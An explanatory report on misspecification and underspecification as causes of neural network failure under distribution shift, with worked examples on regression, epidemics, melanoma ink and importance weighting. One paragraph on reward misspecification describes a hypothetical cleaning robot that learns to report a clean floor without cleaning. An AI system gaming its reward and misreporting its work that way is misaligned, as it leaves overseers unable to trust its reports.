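# Misspecification and underspecification as explanations of neural network failures under distribution shift

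## What are misspecification and underspecification?

Misspecification and underspecification are two explanations of why a neural network can do well on data like its training data and then fail in use. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called parameters. Training is an automatic search for parameter values that make the function's outputs match a collection of examples. Those examples come from particular sources, such as certain hospitals, certain websites, or the levels of one game, and in use the network often receives inputs from other sources. Researchers call this difference distribution shift.

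In a misspecified problem, the network fails because nothing it could have learned would be right in the new setting. In an underspecified problem, many solutions fit the training data about equally well but behave differently in the new setting, and training may return a wrong one. Statisticians have long used the term "misspecification". *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) brought "underspecification" into wide use in machine learning.

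### Hypothesis class, risk and the near-optimal set

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the vocabulary of learning theory with the example of a visitor to an island who has never eaten a papaya and wants to pick out the tasty ones by colour and softness. The visitor tastes a sample and looks for a rule. Each candidate rule is a hypothesis, and the hypothesis class is the set of rules that the learner, here the visitor, can return. The learner chooses this class before seeing any data. It might contain only rules that classify a papaya as tasty when its colour and softness each fall within a certain range. A neural network's hypothesis class is the set of functions that training could reach by adjusting the network's parameters.

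Let P be the training distribution, the source of the papayas that the visitor tastes. The risk of a hypothesis on P is its expected loss on examples drawn from P. This is usually the probability of mislabelling a random papaya for a yes-or-no rule, and the average squared error for a numerical prediction. Computing the risk exactly requires knowing P, so practitioners estimate it on held-out data, which are examples from P that were not used in training.

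Suppose the visitor sails to a second island, where the papayas come from a different distribution, the deployment distribution Q. Each hypothesis also has a risk on Q, which may be far higher than its risk on the first island. The basic guarantees of learning theory assume that every example is drawn independently from the same distribution, so they do not cover the move to the second island. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) classifies shifts by what stays stable. Under covariate shift, only the mix of inputs changes. For example, the second island may grow softer papayas, but a given colour and softness still go with the same taste. Under concept shift, the relation between input and label changes too, as it would if green papayas were the ripe ones on the second island.

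A problem is realizable when the hypothesis class contains the true function, and non-realizable otherwise. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's formal condition is weaker. It requires only that some hypothesis have zero risk on the data distribution P, and such a hypothesis can still be wrong about inputs that P does not produce.

Held-out data seldom single out one best hypothesis, so D'Amour and colleagues work with a set. If R_P(h) is the risk of hypothesis h on P and ε is a small tolerance, the near-optimal set contains every h in the class for which R_P(h) is at most ε above the lowest risk in the class. Performance on P alone gives no serious reason to prefer one member of this set to another. The choice therefore depends on the inductive bias, which is whatever makes a training procedure prefer one data-consistent hypothesis to another: the network's design, its random starting values,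 and the search method.

### Misspecification: a line fitted to a parabola

Suppose that the truth is y = x², without noise, and that the learner can return only straight lines. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* uses a similar picture to explain misspecification. Let the inputs under P be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The line with the lowest average squared error has a slope equal to the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. The covariance is 1/4 − (1/2)(1/3) = 1/12, and the variance is also 1/12, so the slope is 1. The intercept is the mean of y minus the slope times the mean of x, or 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6.

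This line fits fairly well on P, with an average squared error of 1/180, and it accounts for about 94% of the variance in y. But at x = 3 it predicts about 2.8, and the true value is 9.

Had the inputs come from the interval between 2 and 3, the best slope would have been 5 and the intercept about −6.2. That line fits its own interval as well as the earlier line fits the interval from 0 to 1, and it does just as poorly elsewhere. At x = 0 it predicts −6.2, where the true value is 0. On any interval from a to b, the best slope is a + b. Unless the true relation is linear, the best coefficients depend on where the inputs lie. *The Truth about Linear Regression* (Shalizi, 2024) shows this for a square root function.

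This differs from overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in too small a dataset. Here there is no noise, and another million points from P would only confirm the slope of 1 and the intercept of −1/6. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) states more generally that when the truth lies outside the hypothesis class, even infinite data will not lead the learner to it. Statisticians consider misspecification normal. *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026) remarks that there are very few situations in which anyone should think a model is well specified. The practical questions are how large the error is and on which inputs it occurs.

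A class can also fit P perfectly and still contain nothing that works on Q. Suppose the class is all lines, the truth is y = |x|, and P produces only positive inputs. The line y = x then has zero risk on P and predicts held-out data from P perfectly. Now suppose Q spreads its inputs evenly from −1 to 1. No line does well on Q, and the best one, y = 1/2, ignores the input. The problem is realizable on P but misspecified on Q, so a perfect result on P is no evidence that the class contains a hypothesis that works on Q.

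### Underspecification: one growth rate, two epidemics

D'Amour and colleagues introduce underspecification with a simple model of an epidemic, in which S is the share of the population still susceptible and I is the share currently infectious. The model has two parameters. The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The infectious share changes at the rate βSI − I/D, which is new cases minus recoveries.

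At the start almost everybody is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate close to (β − 1/D)I. This growth is exponential, and its speed depends only on β − 1/D. A transmission rate of 0.3 with D = 10 days gives 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a day, and so does a rate of 0.5 with D = 3.33 days, since 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. In both cases infections double about every three and a half days, so the two epidemics look alike in the early counts.

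The two epidemics end very differently because their later course depends on the product of the two parameters, not their difference. The product βD, known as the basic reproduction number or R₀, is the number of people whom one case infects in a fully susceptible population. It is 3 for the first pair and about 1.67 for the second. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* gives a short derivation of the share A of the population that eventually catches the disease. If each case passes the disease on R₀ times, the average person is exposed R₀A times. When exposures fall at random, the chance of escaping all of them is e^(−R₀A), which must equal the share who never fall ill, so A = 1 − e^(−R₀A). Solving this equation gives about 94% of the population for the first pair and 68% for the second. The peaks differ even more. By the formula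 that Gog and Hollingsworth (2021) derive for the same model in *Epidemic interventions*, about 30% of people are infectious at once in the first epidemic and about 9% in the second.

The data in this example come from the model itself, so the hypothesis class contains the truth and misspecification cannot be the explanation. P consists of the early weeks and Q of the later ones. A whole curve of pairs (β, D) lies in the near-optimal set. The two epidemics use up susceptible people at slightly different speeds from the first day, but ordinary noise in case counts hides the difference. The pair a fitting program returns therefore depends on things unrelated to the disease. For example, a program that adjusts an initial guess step by step will stop at the first point of the curve it reaches, so its forecast of the peak depends on that guess. Another kind of information, such as a separate estimate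 of how long patients stay infectious, can identify the right pair. Once D is known to be 10 days, β must be 0.3.

Shalizi's chapter gives an even smaller example. Suppose a regression includes people's weight in pounds and their mass in kilograms. One can raise the coefficient on pounds and lower the coefficient on kilograms to match without changing any prediction, so infinitely many solutions tie for best. If one of the scales breaks, the two columns no longer agree, and the tied solutions make different predictions. Shalizi lists three remedies: find data in which the two columns don't move together, drop one of them, or add another principle, such as a preference for small coefficients. The last remedy gives a unique answer, but the data provide no evidence that it is the right one.

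As the two scales show, underspecification does harm only when members of the near-optimal set disagree on Q. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) accordingly defines the degree of underspecification as the share of the hypothesis class, by volume, made up of models that fit the training and validation data but differ in their predictions on other data. The harm is a selection failure, in which the near-optimal set contains a hypothesis that works on Q but training returns one that does not. D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences in prediction in full-sized networks using stress tests, which evaluate models on inputs chosen to reveal behaviour that held-out data from P cannot.

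### Structural conflict: ink on the skin

A third kind of failure, structural conflict, is easy to mistake for underspecification. It occurs when the class contains a hypothesis that works on Q but does clearly worse on P than its rivals, so optimizing on P rules that hypothesis out. The 2022 journal version of the D'Amour paper explicitly distinguishes this from underspecification. Unlike in a selection failure, training could not have returned the good hypothesis without lowering measured performance, so running it again with other starting values will not help.

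D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the conflict with surgical ink. Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with a violet pen, so photographs of melanomas may show ink more often than photographs of harmless moles do. If so, ink helps predict the label on P, and a network that uses it will outperform an otherwise equal network that ignores it. In a clinic that marks moles of every kind, the network that uses ink will mistake some harmless moles for melanomas.

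*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) measured how surgical ink affected a melanoma-detection network approved as a medical device for the European market. The investigators photographed 130 moles, 107 benign and 23 melanomas, with and without violet markings. The network correctly classified 84.1% of the benign moles without ink but only 45.8% with it, which raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. When the investigators cropped the ink out of the pictures, the network correctly classified 97.2% of the benign moles.

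The experiment leaves little doubt that ink raised the network's melanoma scores. The investigators suggest only that a predominance of ink in the melanoma training images may have been the cause. The results also don't show whether this was a structural conflict or a selection failure, because the study did not train a network that ignored ink to see how much accuracy on P it would lose. If it would lose none, the training data were merely underspecified. In either case, removing ink from the images prevents a network from relying on it, but people still do the groundwork by hand. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) describes annotators outlining each ink mark in ISIC 2019, a dataset of skin images.

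The parabola can produce a conflict too. If Q covers only the interval from 2 to 3, a line with slope 5 fits Q well, but fitting on P excludes it. No line fits well when Q covers a wide range of inputs, so whether a failure counts as misspecification depends on Q as well as on the class.

### Two other uses of the words

Recent work on AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks of many steps, uses "underspecification" for incomplete instructions. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, apply it to requests that lack some critical piece of information. For instance, "list top customers" leaves open whether to rank them by revenue or by number. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified if, even with its context, it does not determine a unique course of action. This resembles underspecification in training,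 because several readings fit the request and the agent may act on the wrong one. But here the missing information is in the user's request, and the agent can ask for it, whereas a training procedure that faces two equally good hypotheses cannot. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts agents by whether they ask a question, state an assumption and carry on, or show no sign of having noticed the gap.

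"Misspecification" has a second meaning in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A reward is misspecified if its designers wrote it so that the highest-scoring behaviour is not the one they wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that receives points for reporting a clean floor may learn to send the report without cleaning. This fault is in the training signal and can cause failures without any distribution shift. In this report, misspecification concerns the hypothesis class, and underspecification concerns what the training data leave open.

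### Why the distinction matters for repair

More data from P doesn't fix misspecification or underspecification. It only helps estimate the slope of the wrong line, or the growth rate of the epidemic, more precisely.

Enlarging the model class can fix misspecification but not underspecification. If the learner can return quadratic curves as well as lines, three points between 0 and 1 are enough to recover x² everywhere, including at x = 3. The epidemic model can already represent the truth, so adding parameters, such as one for a delay before people become infectious, would only create more parameter settings that fit the data equally well.

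Data that distinguish the candidates can resolve underspecification but not misspecification. Counts from the weeks around the peak would be enough to distinguish the two epidemics. The learner limited to lines gains much less from new kinds of data. Given equal numbers of points from the intervals 0 to 1 and 2 to 3, it fits a line with slope 3 and an average squared error of about 0.34, some sixty times the error of a line fitted to either interval alone.

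Enlarging the hypothesis class can remove misspecification but leave the problem underspecified. Suppose the learner may return any continuous curve. Then x² has zero risk on P, but so does a curve that follows the parabola up to x = 1 and continues as a straight line with slope 2. At x = 3, the parabola predicts 9 and the other curve predicts 5. A large neural network has a very rich hypothesis class, so it is much closer to this learner than to the one that could draw only lines.

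## Where does underspecification fit in the standard breakdown of prediction error?

Learning theory's standard breakdown of a model's error does not include underspecification. Its three parts are all sources of error on the training distribution P, so a network can have zero error of all three kinds and still fail on the deployment distribution Q.

### Approximation, estimation and optimization error

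Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, start from the excess risk, which is the returned model's risk minus the lowest risk that any function could have. Noise in the labels may keep that lowest risk above zero. Let h* be the best function of any kind on P, h_F the best one in the hypothesis class F, h_n the one with the lowest loss on the n training examples, and ĥ the one that training actually returns. Then

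R_P(ĥ) − R_P(h*) = [R_P(h_F) − R_P(h*)] + [R_P(h_n) − R_P(h_F)] + [R_P(ĥ) − R_P(h_n)].

The bracketed terms are, in order, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimization error. Bottou and Bousquet average each over random draws of the training set. Approximation error comes from choosing from a limited class of functions. Estimation error comes from seeing n examples instead of the whole distribution. Optimization error comes from stopping the search before it reaches the minimum.

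The line fitted to the parabola y = x² on the interval from 0 to 1 shows approximation error and estimation error. The best line's average squared error of 1/180 is all approximation error. A learner with only two training points draws the line through them, and its average risk is 1/30, or 6/180. The extra 5/180 is estimation error. Stopping the learner's program before the line reached both points would usually add some optimization error.

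The three errors trade off against each other. A larger class of functions lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, which more examples lower. Stopping the search early raises the optimization error but saves computing time. Bottou and Bousquet show that when computing time is the main limit, a rough search using many examples can predict better than an exact search using few.

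The standard breakdown measures error only on P. Bottou and Bousquet also assume, for simplicity, that h_F and h_n are unique, but in an underspecified problem many hypotheses tie or nearly tie. Their error on P is almost the same, so the formula doesn't reflect which one is chosen. *Predicting is not Understanding* treats it as true by definition that a training objective computed on data from P leaves performance on any other distribution underspecified.

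### A split for the deployment distribution

The same method works for Q. One places intermediate hypotheses between the returned model and the best possible function, then takes the differences. The resulting split is a piece of bookkeeping for the present discussion and not an established theorem. Let R_Q* be the lowest risk that any function could have on Q, and let F_ε be the near-optimal set at tolerance ε. If the returned model ĥ belongs to F_ε, its excess risk on Q is the sum of three gaps:

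- Misspecification gap: (lowest R_Q in F) − R_Q*
- Conflict gap: (lowest R_Q in F_ε) − (lowest R_Q in F)
- Selection gap: R_Q(ĥ) − (lowest R_Q in F_ε)

The intermediate terms cancel, so the sum is exact. No gap can be negative, because F is a subset of all functions, F_ε is a subset of F, and ĥ is one member of F_ε.

The closest published counterpart is in *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024), which studies how far data from P can help with prediction on Q. The paper measures risk on Q against the best hypothesis in the class, so the misspecification gap does not appear. It defines the lower pivot as the lowest excess risk on Q among hypotheses whose risk on P is arbitrarily close to the best, and the upper pivot as the highest. The lower pivot is the conflict gap at a tolerance near zero. The distance between the two pivots is the largest selection gap that training could produce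 at that tolerance.

In one of their examples, each input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂. The label is x₁ plus noise, and each hypothesis predicts a constant multiple of either x₁ or x₂. On P the two numbers are always equal, so predicting x₁ and predicting x₂ are equally good. On Q they are independent. Predicting x₁ is still optimal, but predicting x₂ has an excess squared error of 2, twice that of always predicting zero. The conflict gap is zero, and the selection gap may be as large as 2.

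Other theories of distribution shift divide the error differently. *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift* (Sloman, Caprio and Kaski, 2025) bounds the avoidable part of a learner's error by terms for model restrictions, scarce data and shift. This upper bound holds with a certain probability and is not an exact sum. Its shift term measures the distance between the data sources, so it is the same for a learner that predicts x₁ and one that predicts x₂. *ODD* (2025) uses an older idea, the ideal joint hypothesis, which has the lowest combined error on both distributions. If even this hypothesis has a high error, no model trained on P can be expected to do well on Q. If its error is low, some hypothesis does well on both distributions, but training may not find it.

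### Shape and colour

We can calculate the gaps in a small classification problem. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) uses pictures of coloured shapes in which every training image of a given shape has the same colour. Suppose there are equal numbers of two kinds of object, A and B. On P, every A is round and red, and every B is square and blue. On Q, the shapes are the same, but each object's colour is chosen at random, with red and blue equally likely.

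Suppose a network could learn to use either shape or colour, and training leads it to use colour. It makes no mistakes on P, so its approximation, estimation and optimization errors are all zero. It is wrong half the time on Q. The shape rule belongs to the class and makes no mistakes on either distribution, so the misspecification and conflict gaps are zero and the selection gap is 50 percentage points.

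Now suppose the program reduces each picture to its average colour before passing it to the network. The network again makes no mistakes on P and is wrong half the time on Q. But no function of colour alone can do better on Q, so this time the misspecification gap is 50 points and the other two gaps are zero. The two networks give the same answer to every picture, so testing their outputs cannot show which failure occurred. To tell the failures apart, one would have to know what other networks training could have returned.

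In their textbook, Mucsányi and colleagues call a problem underspecified when several features allow perfect accuracy on the training set, which matches the usage above. Their use of "misspecification" can mislead, though, because they apply it when the model picks the wrong feature, which is a selection failure in the terms used here.

### The diagnosis depends on the tolerance

Real features are rarely perfect, so suppose that on P, shape indicates the right kind of object 90% of the time and colour 95% of the time, independently of each other once the kind is known. On Q, shape is still right 90% of the time, but colour is again a coin flip.

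The colour rule now has an error of 5% on P, and the shape rule has an error of 10%. Combining the features does not improve on colour alone, because when the rules disagree, colour is right more often than shape. They disagree on 14% of all objects, with colour right on 9.5% and shape on 4.5%. On Q, however, the colour rule has an error of 50%, while the shape rule has an error of 10%, the lowest possible. A network that uses colour therefore has an error on Q 40 percentage points above the minimum.

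At a tolerance of zero, the near-optimal set contains only the colour rule, so the whole loss counts as structural conflict. Raising the tolerance to 5 points adds the shape rule to the set, and the same loss by the same network then counts as a selection failure.

Two compromise rules lie between these cases. One answers A only if the object is round and red, and the other answers A if it is round or red. Each has an error of 7.5% on P and 30% on Q. If the class contains every rule based on shape and colour, the accounts for a network that uses colour are as follows.

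| Tolerance on P | Best near-optimal rule on Q | Conflict gap | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | Colour, 50% error | 40 points | 0 points |
| 2.5 points | Either compromise, 30% error | 20 points | 20 points |
| 5 points | Shape, 10% error | 0 points | 40 points |

These differences fall within the range that researchers use. The near-optimal set is also called the Rashomon set. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) say that its tolerance typically corresponds to a 1 to 3% drop in accuracy. With a tolerance of 1 point, the loss in the example is all conflict, and with 3 points it is half conflict and half selection. Real sets can also grow quickly as the tolerance increases. *Predictive Multiplicity in Survival Models* (2025) computed them for models used in predictive maintenance. On one dataset, a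 tolerance of 0.01 left a single model, while 0.10, the highest tolerance considered, admitted a wide range.

The size of the set also depends on the baseline for the tolerance. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) measures the tolerance from a reference model chosen in advance, such as a flowchart that a hospital already uses, so a mediocre reference makes the set large. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) instead requires the risk itself to be at most ε. In the noisy example, this set would be empty at ε = 3%, since no rule has an error below 5%.

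No single tolerance is correct, but there are two sensible ways to choose one. The first is to ask how much accuracy on P a user would give up for better behaviour elsewhere. A hospital might gladly accept a loss of 5 points. The second is to ask how small a difference the held-out data can detect. With 50 held-out examples, the standard error of the difference between the colour and shape rules is about 5 points, as large as the difference itself. With 10,000 examples, it is below half a point. With the second method, collecting more data from P can therefore change the diagnosis from underspecification to a clear structural conflict, even though neither the network nor the world has changed. Either diagnosis should be reported with the tolerance used.

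### Finite samples, early stopping and regularization

The split for Q defines the near-optimal set by true risk on P, but a learner sees only a sample. With few examples, it may return a hypothesis outside the set, and the selection gap can then be negative. Suppose a learner in the noisy example picks whichever of the two rules makes fewer mistakes on ten training objects. About 18% of the time, the shape rule makes strictly fewer mistakes, so the learner returns it. This adds 5 points of estimation error on P but reduces error on Q by 40 points. At zero tolerance, the conflict gap is 40 points and the selection gap is −40. The improvement on Q is due to luck, and more data from P would remove it.

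With a finite sample, a learner may also choose the right feature but give it slightly the wrong weight. Better estimates of the weights reduce this error but do not correct a wrong choice of features. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) separates the two errors for linear models that each use a subset of the features. It compares the best subset for the target distribution with the subset selected using the data, fitting each both to the finite sample and to the whole training distribution.

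Bottou and Bousquet model early stopping by letting the search end at any hypothesis whose training loss is within a tolerance ρ of the minimum. The resulting optimization error on P is about the same size as ρ. But on Q, hypotheses whose training losses are within ρ of each other may differ by 40 or 50 points. The path of the search determines which one the program reaches first, so stopping early can widen or narrow the selection gap. Running the search to the end doesn't solve the problem when several hypotheses tie at the minimum.

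Regularization adds a penalty, usually on complexity, to the training loss. Bottou and Bousquet point out that a penalty of suitable strength has the same effect as limiting the class's complexity. If the limit rules out every hypothesis that works on Q, it creates a misspecification gap. A very weak penalty only breaks ties between hypotheses that fit P equally well, so it affects the selection gap.

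Hsu and colleagues include the penalty when they define the near-optimal set, which can change the diagnosis. Suppose the colour and shape rules are both perfectly accurate on P, but the shape rule needs a more complex network, so its penalty is 4 points larger. With a tolerance of 3 points, the shape rule falls outside their set, and a failure to use shape counts as structural conflict. If the set depends on risk alone, as it does above, the same failure counts as selection, which seems the better description because using shape would not have reduced accuracy.

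### Why larger networks shift the error from one gap to another

An overparameterized network has more parameters than it needs to fit its training examples. Adding parameters while keeping every old function available can't increase the misspecification gap, since the old class's best hypothesis on Q is still available. If the best risk on P also stays the same, the new near-optimal set contains everything in the old one, and it may also contain new members that do worse on Q than any of the old ones. The range of risks on Q within the set can therefore widen at either end but can't narrow at either.

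With the noise-free pictures, the network that receives only average colour has a misspecification gap of 50 percentage points. That gap falls to zero if the network receives the full picture and has enough parameters to recognise shape. If training still returns the colour rule, the error on Q is still 50%, but all of it is now a selection gap.

Enlarging a class can also create a conflict. In the noisy version, a network whose only input is shape is right 90% of the time on both distributions. Adding colour to its inputs raises the best accuracy on P to 95%, but a network that reaches this accuracy falls to 50% on Q. Conversely, a class that is too small sometimes causes a conflict gap. For instance, the conflict between the parabola's two intervals disappears once the class includes quadratic curves. The gaps therefore show where the loss arises, but not always how to reduce it.

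Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh (2023), in *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning*, prove that widening a neural network can have opposite effects on the two sides of this account. They use the transfer exponent, r, to describe how well small excess risk on P controls risk on Q. If a hypothesis is worse than the P-optimal one by e on P, it is worse on Q by at most a constant times e^(1/r). With a constant of 1 and e = 0.01, the bound on Q is 0.01 for r = 1, 0.1 for r = 2 and about 0.32 for r = 4.

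For simple two-layer networks, one can construct pairs of distributions P and Q in which each increase in width lowers the P-optimal hypothesis's risk on Q but raises r, so coming close to the optimum on P guarantees less about performance on Q. The construction doesn't show that such pairs are common.

Experiments on image datasets show a similar pattern. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) trained models of different sizes on images where a shortcut feature predicted the label for most but not for a minority, and gave the minority extra weight in training. Larger models did better on average but worse on the group with the highest error. Without the extra weight, models of every size did poorly on that group.

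## What happens under shift when no available hypothesis is correct?

With unlimited data, a misspecified learner converges to the hypothesis in its class that is closest to the truth on P. That hypothesis may do poorly on Q, because which hypothesis is closest depends on the input distribution, just as the best linear fit to a parabola depends on the interval. The results below concern covariate shift, in which only the input distribution changes.

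### Why the closest hypothesis moves with the inputs

Suppose a company quotes a single delivery time for all orders. City orders take four days on average and rural orders take six. The hypothesis class contains only constants, so it is misspecified. If 90% of the training orders come from the city, the quote with the lowest average squared error is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.2 days. If half of the later orders are rural, the best quote is 5 days.

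If the company could quote separate times for city and rural orders, the best quotes would be four and six days whatever the mix of orders. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives the general argument. At any single input, no hypothesis has a lower expected log loss than the true one, so the true hypothesis is also best on average, however common each input is. A misspecified class usually has no member that is best at every input, so which member is best on average depends on how often each input occurs.

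More flexible models are subject to the same effect. Even a very flexible class can be misspecified, for instance if it contains only smooth functions and the truth is not smooth. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, study kernel ridge regression, which can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves. They prove that the fitted function converges to the projection of the truth onto the class, which is the member with the smallest average squared distance from the truth, averaged over P in ordinary training.

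### Reweighting by the density ratio

If Q is known, importance weighting can correct the target. It multiplies the loss on each training example by the density ratio, which is the input's probability density under Q divided by its density under P. Rural orders make up 10% of P and 50% of Q, so each rural order gets a weight of 5 and each city order gets a weight of 5/9. In a sample of 90 city orders and 10 rural ones, each group then has a total weight of 50, and the weighted average is 5 days.

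Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out when weighting the training examples helps. For large samples, the test-to-training density ratio gives the best weights if the model is misspecified, and equal weights are best if it is correct. For moderate samples, the best weights are in between, and Shimodaira chooses them with a criterion that estimates the expected loss.

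Equal weights can give a more accurate estimate because weighting adds noise. If delivery times vary as much within the city as within rural areas, the weighted average of the 100 orders is as noisy as a plain average of 36. If city and rural orders had taken equally long on average, both averages would have converged to the right quote, and weighting would only have added noise. With only ten orders in the same proportions, the weighted average is as noisy as a plain average of 3.6 orders. The plain average of all ten is still 0.8 days too low on average, but its expected squared error is smaller than the weighted average's if the standard deviation of a single delivery time exceeds about 1.9 days.

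In an experiment with a deliberately misspecified neural class, *TILT* (2026) found that exact importance weighting deteriorated rapidly as the shift grew, because the density ratios became more variable. One remedy is to cap the largest weights. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (Liu and Guo, 2025) proves that kernel methods with capped weights can still converge quickly when the density ratio is unbounded and the truth lies outside the class. However, the paper assumes a mild form of misspecification, in which the class has members arbitrarily close to the truth on average. The error can therefore still fall to zero, which is impossible when the class has no such members.

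Weighting may also do little for a network that can fit every training example, because a loss of zero on each example stays zero under any positive weights. Byrd and Lipton (2019), as described by Gogolashvili and colleagues, found that weights affected a deep classifier early in training, but that the effect faded once the network had separated the positive and negative examples. Importance weighting can lead a misspecified learner to the best hypothesis on Q, but it doesn't distinguish between hypotheses that fit all the training data.

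### Maximum likelihood with a correct class

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameter values that make the observed labels most probable. When the label noise is normally distributed with constant variance, this is equivalent to least squares. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that if a parametric class contains the truth, plain maximum likelihood on data from P is minimax optimal on Q, meaning that no other method has a lower worst-case error, up to a constant factor.

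With n examples, the excess risk on Q is roughly Tr(I_Q I_P⁻¹)/n, where I_P and I_Q are the Fisher information matrices on each distribution. Fisher information measures how sharply the expected loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values. Consider linear regression with ten independent inputs, each with mean zero and variance one on P. If Q shifts the mean vector by a distance of 10 and changes nothing else, the trace rises from 10 to 10² + 10 = 110. The learner then needs about eleven times as much data for the same accuracy, but its excess risk still goes to zero as n grows. The theorem applies here even though the density ratio is unbounded.

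The theorem requires that data from P identify the parameters, so I_P must be invertible. This condition fails for the regression on both pounds and kilograms. Some ties are harmless, and Ge and colleagues extend their result to a model in which reversing the sign of every parameter leaves all predictions unchanged on both P and Q. They also argue that modern models are so expressive that they are approximately well specified. That may be true, but the problem can also be underspecified with such a model, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

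Ge and colleagues show that when the hypothesis class is misspecified, maximum likelihood can converge to a suboptimal hypothesis for Q in cases where weighted maximum likelihood converges to the best one in the class. Their guarantee for the weighted version requires a bounded density ratio.

### How least squares can amplify a small error

Often nobody knows Q in advance, so the weights can't be computed. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows that even when the class is only slightly wrong, least squares can amplify the resulting error under shift, and infinite data doesn't prevent this.

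They assume that some hypothesis in the class is within e of the truth at every input and that no input is more than C times as likely on Q as on P. That hypothesis then has an average squared error of at most e² on any distribution. With infinite data, least squares returns the hypothesis with the lowest squared error on P, so its error on P is also at most e². Moving to Q multiplies this error by at most C, so the error on Q is at most Ce². With finite data, the bound has larger constants and an extra term proportional to C/n.

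Amortila and colleagues construct a case that comes arbitrarily close to this bound, even though the class contains a hypothesis whose error on Q is at most e². With e = 0.05 and C = 25, the inputs on P are uniform between 0 and 1, and each label is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, so the right prediction is 0.5 everywhere. On Q, the inputs are uniform between 0 and 0.04. This interval holds 4% of the inputs on P and all of them on Q, so the density ratio there is 25.

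The class contains two predictors. The good predictor outputs 0.55 everywhere, so it is always off by 0.05. The bad predictor outputs exactly the right value, 0.5, for inputs above 0.04 and very slightly less than 0.75 for inputs below 0.04. The table rounds the bad predictor's error on the lower inputs to 0.25 and includes the average of the two predictors for comparison.

| Predictor | Error below 0.04 | Error above 0.04 | Squared error on P | Squared error on Q |
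|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Bad | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0625 |
| Average of the two | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.0015 | 0.0225 |

Because the bad predictor's error is slightly below 0.25, its squared error on P is slightly below 0.0025, so least squares selects it over the good predictor. On Q, its squared error is 25 times that of the good predictor. Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification. A learner that can also return mixtures of the two predictors would select their average, which only reduces the factor from 25 to 9.

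Misspecification accounts for only 0.0025 of the 0.0625. Almost all of the rest is a selection gap, because the two predictors nearly tie on P. If the bad predictor's error is 0.249, for example, their squared errors on P differ by 0.00002. It would take about ten million held-out examples to reduce the standard error of the measured difference to that size.

The same damage can occur when the two predictors' errors on P are further apart. Any bad predictor that errs by between 0.05 and 0.25 on the small interval and nowhere else will do better than the good predictor on P and worse on Q. If it errs by 0.2 there, its squared error is 0.0016 on P and 0.04 on Q. At a tolerance below 0.0009, the good predictor then falls outside the near-optimal set, and the loss counts as structural conflict.

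The small misspecification makes this possible. If the class contained the truth, a hypothesis could tie for best on P only by matching the truth on practically every input that P produces. Because the density ratio is at most 25, it would also be right on Q. When the best hypothesis has a squared error of 0.0025, another hypothesis can have the same error on P but concentrate it on a few inputs, and Q may consist entirely of those inputs.

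*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) splits the error on Q into three terms: the squared error of the best hypothesis in the class, the squared distance between that hypothesis and the returned one, and an interaction between the two deviations. In the example, these are 0.05² = 0.0025, 0.2² = 0.04 and 2 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.02, for a total of 0.0625. The interaction term is positive here because both deviations have the same sign. When the signs differ, it reduces the error. The paper applies this analysis to experiments in which the learner chooses its own training inputs and so creates a shift itself. Its method searches for inputs that are informative, resemble Q and make the interaction term favourable. In the paper's tests, this method predicted better than methods that ignored the interaction.

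The 25-fold loss is a worst case, built for the purpose. Amortila and colleagues leave open how common amplification is in practice.

### Disagreement-based regression

The bad predictor has lower loss on P because it is slightly better on the 96% of inputs where the two predictors nearly agree. Amortila and colleagues therefore propose disagreement-based regression, which compares two hypotheses, f and g, using only the training examples where their predictions differ by at least a threshold τ. On these examples, it computes how much f's squared loss exceeds g's. A hypothesis's score is its largest excess loss against any other hypothesis in the class, and the method returns the hypothesis with the lowest score.

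Their main guarantee uses τ = 3e, which is 0.15 in the example. For inputs above 0.04, the two predictors differ by only 0.05, less than τ, so the comparison drops those inputs. It keeps the inputs below 0.04, where the predictors differ by about 0.2. On these inputs, the bad predictor's squared error is 0.06 larger than the good predictor's. Averaged over all of P, this gives the bad predictor a score of 0.0024. The good predictor's score is zero, from the comparison with itself, so the method returns the good predictor.

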